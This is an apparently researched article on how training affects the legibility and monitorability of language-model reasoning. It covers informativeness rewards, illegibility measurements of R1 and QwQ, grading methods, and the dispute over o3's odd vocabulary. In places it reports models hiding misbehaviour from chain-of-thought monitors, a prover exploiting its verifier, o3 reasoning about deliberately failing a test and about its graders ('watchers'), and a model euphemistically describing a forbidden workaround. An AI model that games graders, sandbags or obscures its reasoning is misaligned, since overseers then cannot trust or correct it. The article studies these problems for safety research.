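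The experiments use mutual information, which here measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output once they have seen the prompt. If each output has the same probability after any chain of thought the model might write for that prompt, reading one doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero.

GRPO already samples a group of n outputs for each prompt x, which makes the quantity cheap to estimate. For an output oᵢ of length |oᵢ| that followed the reasoning zᵢ, the reward is

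(1/|oᵢ|) × [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σ_k π(oᵢ | x, z_k))].

The second term uses the average probability of the same output after each chain of thought in the group. Suppose the output is one token and the group has two chains of thought. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If it has a probability of 0.8 after both, the reward is 0. Computing the reward requires no labels or grading. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) earlier used a similar reward as one term among several during ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Anwar and colleagues apply it in a separate stage afterwards.

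They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of each group, so that training concentrates on the rest. And they limit how far the output may move from what the original model would have written after the same reasoning. Mutual information doesn't depend on what words mean, so it would be just as high if botched work reliably followed plans to do the task properly. The limit discourages the model from giving old reasoning a new meaning, but leaves it free to reason differently.

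### How well it worked

In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty so that it reasoned briefly, then used their method to repair the penalty's effects. A language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for readability and completeness, and the score below combines the two. All figures are for GPQA Diamond except those in the last column.

| Version | Median length in tokens | Score | Accuracy | Accuracy on AIME |
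|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| 100 steps of length penalty | 367 | 3.62 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| 200 steps of length penalty | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| 200 steps, then informativeness training | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% | 64.2% |

The last version regained 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length, and its accuracy rose slightly. But it closely resembles the version in the second row, which had less of the length penalty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the two versions had almost the same length and score. On AIME, the version with less penalty scored slightly higher (3.73 against 3.69) with slightly shorter reasoning. Much of the repair may therefore come from letting the model write more, which a developer could also do by stopping the length penalty earlier.

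The other tests provide stronger evidence. Anwar and colleagues took two models whose earlier training had left them misbehaving in ways their reasoning often didn't reveal. After informativeness training, both misbehaved less, and a monitor that read their reasoning caught a far larger share of the remaining misbehavior. One of the models wrote code, and the share of tasks it solved properly rose from 11% to 49%. The old version of that model solved 48% when given the new version's reasoning, so the improvement came from the reasoning, which was tied to doing the task properly. Without the limit on outputs, training raised the share to only 21%, and the monitor falsely flagged 20% of honest solutions instead of 4%.

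There were also gains in a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation that nobody had deliberately made worse. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a small monitor predicted from the model's partial reasoning whether its response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, weighted equally between safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The share of unsafe responses fell from 25.7% to 19.0%.

### Reward terms and their alternatives

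Developers can also influence an ignored property without rewarding it. Supervised training on clean examples before reinforcement learning is often the easiest way. On Yu and colleagues' puzzles, 64 explanations were enough to make the later reasoning much more informative. But this training only sets the starting point for reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues' prover was first trained on human-written derivations, and correctness-only training still made its solutions unreadable. Training on clean examples can also worsen performance on other tasks. Damani and colleagues used 500 problems with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1 for supervised training, which lowered accuracy outside maths by 7 points. They attribute the drop to forgetting.

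A KL penalty doesn't require a list of properties to protect, but it penalizes useful changes too, and the one in the prover-verifier experiments was too small to keep solutions readable. Anwar and colleagues use a narrower limit that doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model reasons.

Filtering removes text with the unwanted property before the model learns from it. Filtering the model's own samples acts much like a penalty. In the Ukrainian maths experiment, discarding mostly English samples gave about the same accuracy as a language-consistency reward. Filtering documents earlier in training targets habits the model would learn from those documents. One of Anwar and colleagues' test models had learned its uninformative reasoning from documents alone, with no reward acting on the reasoning. Removing such documents would presumably have prevented the problem. Document filtering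 wouldn't stop a habit that first appears during reinforcement learning, as the prover's did.

An added reward term makes most sense for a property that developers can measure and that training keeps degrading. It seems to do the least harm when it acts on only part of the system. Kim and Lee put legibility in a separate network, Ma and colleagues assigned credit to the confidence statement separately, and Anwar and colleagues applied their reward only to the reasoning and their limit only to the output. Damani and colleagues also tried leaving the correctness-only model unchanged and training a second model to estimate its confidence. Calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to the 0.03 from the Brier term, and accuracy did not change, but this approach required training and running two large models.

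### The limits of penalties and rewards

Each of these rewards uses a measure of the property, and the measure can improve while the property doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. The prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool. Yet people were no better at judging solutions from later rounds. That comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws.

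Training a model to improve one property can also worsen another that the objective still ignores. Anwar and colleagues' objective, for example, doesn't score length. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B on ethical judgements, its average reasoning grew from 33 sentences to 61 after 50 steps and 109 after 100, and they chose the 50-step version after seeing this. The share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose only from 15% to 18%, which could be chance. The deliberate failures that Tan and colleagues describe are worse, because the model gives up accuracy to improve its calibration.

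Penalising what a model's reasoning says can hide a behaviour without removing it. Anwar and colleagues' reward avoids the most direct form of pressure to hide behaviour because it includes no judgement of whether the reasoning looks acceptable. They don't claim that any objective can guarantee honest reasoning.

A developer can catch some of these failures by testing with a reader that took no part in training. The prover-verifier experiments used human checkers for this, and Anwar and colleagues used separate graders and monitors. The test also needs to measure output length and accuracy on unrelated tasks. Otherwise it would miss the growing verbosity of GPT-OSS-20B and the 7-point drop in accuracy that Damani and colleagues' supervised start caused outside maths.

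## Measurements of unreadable reasoning in released models

A developer can have an outside reader check a model's reasoning at any point during training, but everyone else has to wait for the release and work from the finished text. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the reasoning of 14 models this way and concluded that RLVR sometimes makes it unreadable. These results were among the main evidence for that view outside OpenAI's models. In 2026, another researcher repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 through a different hosting company and no longer found the gibberish.

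### Grading 14 models

Jose used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make it harder. He tested ten reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. For comparison, he also tested DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. He split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility.

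A score of 1 meant ordinary prose. R1's reasoning covered most of the scale on one question, which asked how many organic products form when a type of bromobenzene reacts with sodium amide. At 3 the text was condensed. At 5 it contained stray words, as in "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". At 8 it was almost entirely disconnected ("Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one"), although the answer still appeared in it. Jose considered text above 5 hard to monitor.

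All four reasoning models that Jose tested outside the Claude family sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, but the Claude models did not. The reasoning became less legible towards the end of a chain of thought. It was also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. The final answers were always legible.

Jose blamed reinforcement learning for the illegibility, mainly because DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, almost never wrote illegible text. But this comparison doesn't control for length. V3 isn't a reasoning model, so it probably wrote much less per question, and the beginnings of the reasoning models' chains of thought were usually legible too.

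### Whether QwQ needed the unreadable text

To test whether illegible text helped QwQ answer correctly, Jose cut the model's reasoning at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave it only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%. He concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model.

Commenters on his post objected that the cut also removes useful text. A chain of thought might contain nonsense followed by the decisive step in plain English, and cutting at the nonsense would remove that step too, so accuracy would fall even if the nonsense did nothing. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results. Smaller chunks keep the legible text just before the nonsense, but the test still discards everything after it. A useful control would be to cut legible chains of thought at the same depth and see whether accuracy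 falls as far.

The commenters preferred to remove only the nonsensical words and fine-tune the model on the rest, much like the test proposed for the small maths models. One gave a 90% probability that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for reasoning as garbled as that of OpenAI's o3, partly because it is hard to tell which words matter. He had asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, and it could not make sense of it. Biddulph suggested replacing the nonsense with dots, in case the model was using it only as extra time to compute. Jose had meant to try something similar but never did.

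His other test was better designed. He sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness within each question, so that differences in difficulty between questions couldn't distort the result. The average correlation was 0.061, which would account for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 answers per question its standard error is about 0.1, so chance alone would produce both signs. Grading errors would also pull the average towards zero and could obscure a modest link.

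Jose took the result to mean that illegible reasoning works about as well as legible reasoning and no better. If so, the reward function is almost entirely indifferent to illegibility in QwQ, and a developer should be able to train it away with little loss of accuracy. Jose drew the same conclusion, though he shares Korbak and colleagues' worry about supervising reasoning directly.

Bernick (2026), who examined the grading in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also gave QwQ complete chains of thought to answer from and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on the same question. The more illegible chains helped more, but this effect disappeared once Bernick adjusted for length.

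### The same model through another host

Anyone can download R1, so many companies run it and sell access. Jose used OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of these hosts, and his R1 requests went to Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and found its reasoning fluent even on long, hard problems. To nostalgebraist, Jose's excerpts looked like the output of a badly configured server, with words apparently drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary.

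For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita. Both runs collected three answers to each of 100 questions and used GPT-4o to grade the reasoning.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
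| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The grader criticized those three for repetition, unclear phrasing and convoluted chemical names. The Targon figures come from the data Jose shared. His paper reported that 29.4% of the reasoning was highly illegible, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from those files.

The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's version was the faulty one. If all the answers are treated as independent, the fall in incorrect answers is about three standard errors, while the rise in fully correct ones is only about one and could be chance.

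Illegible text was also associated with wrong answers. Of the 60 chains of thought from Targon that scored 7 or more, 42 led to a wrong answer. On the questions where Targon's average score was at least 7, its answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it selects questions on which Targon happened to do badly, and a fresh run would probably have done somewhat better.

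Nobody has identified the fault. Hosts often store a model's numbers with less precision to save memory, which can damage its output, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies used the same 8-bit format. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version for comparison. Jose also observed that the final answers were legible, which does not fit well with a server fault that worsens with length, because the answers came last.

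The original averages were close, at 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. This was an early sign that training might not be the main cause of illegibility. If it were, the readable examples and language reward that DeepSeek added for R1 should have made more difference.

Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he had relied on OpenRouter's labels to choose hosts and should have tested which ones ran the model properly. He still thinks the QwQ results may hold because they seem less sensitive to the host, but he isn't confident of this. He also defends the possibility that illegible text helps a model somewhat, but less than legible reasoning would. In that case, a monitor would miss something useful even though answers reached through illegible text were less accurate.

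nostalgebraist replied that this was possible, and had meant only that the illegible text did no better than legible text would have. A developer needs this comparison to decide whether suppressing illegible text would lower the reward. On R1 it apparently would not, because the legible version was at least as accurate.

### Server faults that resemble training effects

Hosts often differ in how they run the same model. For *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature at zero so that the model should always pick its most probable next token. They compared about 500,000 tokens from each host with the predictions of a copy they ran themselves. Some hosts matched the copy much more closely than others. A larger deviation means that a host ran the model differently, not necessarily worse. *When Is the Same Model Not the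 Same Service?* (2026) raises the possibility that hosts also watermark or fine-tune the models they advertise.

A developer can make such mistakes with its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a configuration error that affected some of its servers from August 25 to September 2, 2025. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked Claude a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some code it wrote had obvious syntax errors.

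The same models didn't mix languages when served through Amazon's and Google's platforms, and the problem went away when Anthropic reversed the change. An outsider who collected the mixed-language replies could easily have blamed Claude's latest round of training.

Testing a host's accuracy, as Jose wished he had done, may not catch a fault like this. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In the R1 case, comparing only the number of fully correct answers wouldn't have clearly separated Targon from Novita. Comparing tokens with a reference copy is more sensitive, but it requires the model's weights, so researchers can't do it for a closed model. It also requires enough hardware to run the model, which is expensive for R1 because it has 671 billion parameters.

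### What a grader counts as illegible

The grader is another source of error. Readers had told Jose that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting. Bernick, who also had trouble reproducing the R1 result, found that different grader models gave inconsistent scores to the same kind of text. The graders also seemed to mark Chinese words as illegible even where the words made sense in context.

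Language mixing and gibberish call for different responses. A monitor that reads both English and Chinese can follow a mixture of the two, but gibberish may be a server fault, a by-product of training or encoded reasoning. Text with an illegibility score of 5 could be language mixing, any of these kinds of gibberish, or convoluted prose about chemical names.

*CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, asks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate what percentage of a solution is illegible or irrelevant to the task, then averages their answers. Averaging reduces the effect of any one grader's quirks, but not of mistakes they share. If all three mistook a correct Chinese phrase for corrupted text, the average would be too high. The percentage also combines unreadable text with readable digressions, which a monitor could easily follow.

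### Scoring legibility and coverage separately

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by a team at Google DeepMind, uses a grader model to score reasoning from 0 to 4 on each of two properties, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same output.

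The paper's grading instructions use the example of finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. Reasoning that says only that the model must compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from. A complete solution in German to the English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The team chose this strict rule because a monitor should flag an unexpected switch of language. The two scores together still distinguish the German solution from gibberish, which gets 0 for both.

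To test the grader, the team gave it reasoning they had deliberately made worse. Encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or replacing words with nonsense reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting steps lowered coverage but often left legibility intact.

The team then graded five models on hard science, maths and puzzle questions. They counted only correct answers, to measure transparency separately from ability, since a model may write badly because it is failing at the question. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

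| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Pro) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

The paper came out in October 2025, the same month as Jose's, and gives R1 an almost perfect score for legibility. No chain of thought from any model scored below 2. Most of Jose's worst examples ended in wrong answers, which the paper left out, and this explains part of the disagreement but probably not all of it. At most 18 of the 60 worst chains of thought from Targon led to a fully correct answer. That run had about 108 fully correct answers, so up to a sixth of them could have come with badly garbled reasoning.

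Coverage revealed problems that legibility didn't. In some cases R1 left out most of the calculations, and Qwen3-235B appeared to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess. However, the differences between models are small, and changing the grader moved Qwen3's legibility by 3.7 points, more than the gap between any two of the other four models. Both graders are Gemini models, so swapping them can't rule out that they favour Gemini's way of writing.

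The team recommends that developers use the scores as an early warning, comparing versions of a model as they change its training. It advises against using the scores as a training objective, since a model might learn to game them.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

Roytburg and colleagues' measure, transfer utility, doesn't rely on a grader's opinion. It uses the test described earlier, in which weaker models continue cut-off reasoning. The main score averages the weaker models' accuracy over cuts at 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of the steps. If a weaker model fails at every cut up to 60% and succeeds at every later one, the chain of thought scores 0.4.

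A second score measures how evenly the help is spread. Roytburg and colleagues recorded the cut at which the weaker model first got the answer for each chain of thought, then calculated the entropy of these positions. The score is 0% if the weaker model always first succeeds at the same point and 100% if the first successes are spread evenly. A model whose crucial step always comes at the end would score low.

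The study used more than 84,000 chains of thought on competition maths, GPQA and logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and models can tie on brevity.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank | Evenness rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
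| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

R1 and QwQ, two of the models that Jose found illegible, rank third and fourth on transfer scores, which measure how much a model's reasoning helps a weaker reader. The comparison isn't exact, because the scores cover only problems that every model solved, which are probably easier than most of Jose's. Still, these rankings would be hard to explain if the two models normally produced garbled text.

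Longer reasoning tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.68, which makes sense because a longer text can spell out more steps. The ranking stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it. The ranking also changed little when they used only the text before the answer first appeared, so the score doesn't just reflect the answer leaking early.

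They also report that more accurate models tend to transfer worse, with a correlation of −0.39, and suggest that current training produces reasoning that suits strong models but that weak models can't follow. The overall rankings support this only weakly. Across the table's 12 rows, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer is about −0.17, which could easily be chance, and Kimi-K2-Thinking is near the top on both.

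To test whether transfer utility is related to how well reasoning can be monitored, the team asked small models to judge whether a chain of thought was correct. In maths, these monitors did better on reasoning from models with high transfer scores. Their performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags with the share of its flags that are right. On mistakes the reasoning models made naturally, F1 was 0.85 for R1 and 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, but 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B.

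On GPQA, transfer utility had no clear relationship with monitoring after adjusting for length. A small model lacks the knowledge to check an argument in graduate-level chemistry, however clearly the argument is written, so reasoning that is easy to build on can still be hard to check.

Roytburg and colleagues also scored the same solutions with three reward models, which are networks trained to grade outputs. Among correct solutions, the scores barely correlated with transfer utility. Training on such scores, much like training on a reward for correct answers, would therefore put little direct pressure on a model to write reasoning that a weaker model can use.

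### The missing training history

Even a sound measurement of a finished model can't show what the reward did to it. The Qwen3-235B model Jose tested had gone through two stages of fine-tuning on clean reasoning, one of them after a stage of reinforcement learning. If it writes legibly, that may be because of the fine-tuning. Jose also suggested that Claude's reasoning might be legible because Claude receives less RLVR than other leading models, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

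The R1 rerun has the same limitation. It removes most of the evidence that R1 writes gibberish, but it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers leaves readability unchanged, because DeepSeek had also trained R1 to be readable. R1-Zero, which had no such training, would be a better test, but nostalgebraist didn't rerun it. R1-Zero and its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, are both public, so a researcher with enough hardware could run them on the same server, compare chains of thought of equal length, and score gibberish separately from language mixing.

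## Strange wording in closed models and the dispute over its cause

Nobody outside OpenAI can run that comparison on o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, because OpenAI publishes neither the model's weights nor its raw reasoning. Outsiders rely on OpenAI's own reports, accounts from a few organisations that it allowed to read the reasoning during safety tests, and excerpts that nostalgebraist obtained and published independently. These sources show a very odd vocabulary, at least some of which spread during reinforcement learning. Researchers still disagree about whether this normally happens when a reward doesn't depend on wording or whether something went wrong with o3 in particular.

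### The vocabulary of o3

o3's reasoning on a graduate-level chemistry question included "Start with cyclohexanone ring overshadow parted" and, soon after, "Use bridging illusions." nostalgebraist, who published the excerpt, found the same few words in o3's reasoning on other subjects, including "disclaim", "vantage" and "marinade", sometimes repeated in long loops.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, looked for such words by comparing how often they appear in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. According to one participant in the later debate, their 2025 paper shows "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in reasoning on GPQA science questions as on the web. The ratio depends heavily on how rare the word normally is. If "overshadow" makes up one in ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate is 0.6% of the words in the reasoning, and if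 it makes up one in a million, the share is 6%. Both shares are too high for the word to be an occasional slip. The odd words were also more common on GPQA than in the tests for deception, so the deception tests didn't provoke them.

Counting finds rare words but can miss ordinary words used with a new meaning, so researchers had to read transcripts by hand to find those. In a post OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved during its capability training (the reinforcement learning meant to make it better at tasks), before any safety training. They were studying metagaming, their term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. Metagaming became more common during training, even in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

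Early in training, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", its unexpected words for graders and monitors. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the test's scenario, such as whoever might be scoring the answer.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the meaning of these words changed. They may be right, but a change of topic could produce the same figures. Suppose the model uses "watchers" 10 times for characters in a story and in one of every ten mentions of a grader. If mentions of graders rise from 10 to 200 and the story uses stay at 10, the uses of "watchers" for a grader rise from 1 to 20. The share of "watchers" that refers to a grader rises from 9% to 67%, although the model names graders exactly as it did before. A better count would record which word the model used for every mention of a grader at each stage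 of training.

Metagaming, or thinking about the grader, may help a model earn reward, which would make it a coupled property. It is much harder to see how calling the grader "watchers" rather than "graders" would help. The choice of word is probably reward-indifferent, so training would reinforce whichever word happened to be in successful answers.

o3's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when the full text is available. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen quotes o3 working out whether to fail a test deliberately. Most of the passage is clipped but understandable English about what the test's designers would expect. Then o3 writes, "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". Schoen thinks reasoning like this is consistent with many incompatible explanations of why the model acted as it did.

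### Later OpenAI models

Some of the vocabulary carried over into the GPT-5 series. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI reports that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five of the tests for deception, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

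In November 2025, METR read 81 transcripts from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It found several cases of what it calls non-standard language, similar to GPT-5's but perhaps less frequent. In one, the model wrote that a stored solution might be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". A crate is a package of code in the programming language Rust, but "code illusions" has no standard meaning. Another excerpt, "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", only leaves out some words. METR drew no firm conclusions because the sample was small.

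The next documented change was an increase in language mixing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, from February 2026, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, so a monitor that knew both languages could follow many of them. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into loops. The measure would miss a switch into French or Spanish, which use the Latin alphabet.

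By September 2026, OpenAI was more worried about how little its newest model wrote than about its wording. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning, read alone, gave a monitor less information about the model's behaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed, and some of the reasoning was empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In one coding test, its wording was also "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", because it tended to describe a forbidden workaround as a normal way of organising code.

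That is a euphemism in standard English, so a count of rare words would miss it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

### The case that drift is the default

Schoen has argued in forum discussions that when training rewards only outcomes and developers take no countermeasures, words will shift in meaning. Schoen compares o3's reasoning before safety training to hurried notes on a phone, in a shorthand that has evolved until only its owner can read it, but doesn't think that models invent a new language. Such a shorthand would be enough to make misbehaviour harder to spot.

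Apart from o3, Schoen cites R1-Zero, whose poor readability DeepSeek set out to correct, and OpenAI's prover, whose solutions became unintelligible when it was rewarded only for correctness. Another example is Meta's coding model CWM. Its developers reported that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later if some answers containing it succeed. They said long software tasks were especially prone to this. The same mechanism produced nonsense in the small maths models.

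If drift is the default, readable reasoning needs an explanation. Schoen's explanation is that developers put pressure on the reasoning, deliberately or not. Claude's reasoning reads like a polite assistant's answer, and the reasoning of newer OpenAI models increasingly does too. Schoen thinks this is a reason to ask what the developers did to the reasoning, and that treating it simply as a sign of better training lets companies off too lightly.

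The two sides disagree less about whether the drift could be removed. Schoen thinks developers could probably prevent it easily without a large loss of performance, but doubts they will be disciplined enough to do so, or to check whether the reasoning becomes less honest as a result.

### The case that o3 is an outlier

nostalgebraist has read a great deal of reasoning from Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and other model families, and finds nothing in them remotely as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. R1's reasoning, which had looked like a second example, was legible once a different company hosted it.

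On this view, success at today's tasks doesn't require reasoning to be either readable or strange. The outcome depends on messy details of training and on the model's habits when reinforcement learning begins. nostalgebraist accepts that Meta's result is some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but points out that it doesn't explain why o3 differs so much from its competitors. Sullivan and Koller's novelty hypothesis doesn't explain the difference either, since other leading models have presumably faced unfamiliar tasks too.

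Another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, examined the terse style that some readers take for the start of a private language. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty, and on puzzles about ordering animals the model began to abbreviate their names. The abbreviations should have taken fewer tokens if the model was inventing an efficient code, but "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and 1a3orn's version with the full words restored took 89.

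1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write quick notes. A stray Chinese phrase in one chain of thought supports this, because it contained a wrong character that is pronounced like the right one. People easily make this mistake when typing Chinese phonetically, and the model probably learned it from their writing, since it doesn't type.

This is good evidence about where V3.2's shorthand came from, but weaker evidence about what happens without countermeasures, because DeepSeek also rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language. It also doesn't explain o3's vocabulary, since people don't fill hurried notes with words like "vantage" and "marinade". 1a3orn attributes that vocabulary to bugs, and expects that a better training set-up would have given OpenAI both clearer reasoning and better performance. At first 1a3orn suspected that the published excerpts were the strangest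 in a thousand. After seeing the word counts, 1a3orn accepted that the odd words are very common, but still regarded the published examples as cherry-picked.

nostalgebraist's most serious complaint is that Schoen's position seems compatible with any observation. If a model's reasoning is illegible, that counts as evidence of drift. If it is legible, the developer must have applied pressure, which outsiders usually can't check. The complaint has some force, but it works in the other direction as well. "Messy details of the training" can also explain any result after the fact. Schoen notes that such explanations didn't predict the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, and nostalgebraist concedes that calling them typical of OpenAI's models came only after they had appeared.

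### What safety training did to o3

Both sides had to revise their view of o3 when transcripts from before its safety training became available. The repetitive filler that had made o3 notorious, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", was much rarer in those transcripts. The discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* includes the same comparison. Schoen now attributes most of the repetition to the later safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on example reasoning.

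The loops are therefore poor evidence about what rewarding outcomes does. They also complicate Schoen's account of readable models, because here a developer did put pressure on the reasoning and part of it became less readable. Schoen replies that there are many kinds of pressure, and this one did not reward clear English. nostalgebraist answers that if the effect on o3 surprised everyone, nobody should be confident about what a different kind of pressure did to Claude.

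Nobody has explained why the safety training had this effect. Developers often have a model write the training examples, so the examples may have contained the odd words, and training the model to imitate them would then have made it use those words more often. Comparing the frequency of "disclaim" in the examples with its frequency in the model's output before and after fine-tuning would test this.

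The finding also doesn't explain some of the strange wording. The passage about "overshadow parted illusions" and the words "watchers" and "scoreboard" all date from before safety training. Even these early transcripts are, according to nostalgebraist, much less legible than the reasoning of any other model, including R1-Zero.

### Whether the odd words do anything

nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of its own favourite words and asked it to work out what they meant. It tried ciphers, word lengths and synonyms, apparently baffled. Partway through, it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase of filler 14 times, without making any connection between this and the phrase it was analysing.

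Schoen doubts that this reveals much, because a model might use a word while reasoning and still be unable to explain it when a user presents it as a puzzle. Schoen distinguishes the claim that the repeated strings do nothing, which is almost certainly true, from the claim that the odd words never do anything, which is certainly false. For example, "watchers" plainly stands for something in "watchers might check".

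The two agree that deleting the odd words from o3's reasoning would probably do harm, but that doesn't mean the wording has to be odd. Deleting "watchers" removes a reference to the grader, while replacing it with "graders" keeps the reference and changes only the label. A finished model might still do a little worse with unfamiliar labels, as QwQ did when researchers blocked its English words. As with the small maths models, the fairer test would be to fine-tune a copy on the edited transcripts. If the copy then earned as much reward, the odd vocabulary would not be needed to earn it. Only OpenAI could run this experiment on o3.

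### Habits passed from one model to the next

Developers often train a model on its predecessor's reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on o3's transcripts in this way, which would explain why the word "illusions" turns up in both. The models may also share a base model, so the shared vocabulary doesn't prove that the GPT-5 models picked it up from the transcripts.

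A developer could filter out the strange passages before training a new model on the transcripts. One commenter suggests that OpenAI may have tried this, but that almost every o3 transcript contains some odd wording, so a strict filter would have left too little to train on. The new model would then start with any habits that survived the filter, and reinforcement learning might well preserve them.

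If GPT-5 learned its odd words from o3, the two models count as one observation of drift rather than two, which is why 1a3orn does not count the later models separately. Likewise, if Kimi or Qwen learned partly from other developers' readable transcripts, a long list of readable model families may contain only a few independent cases.

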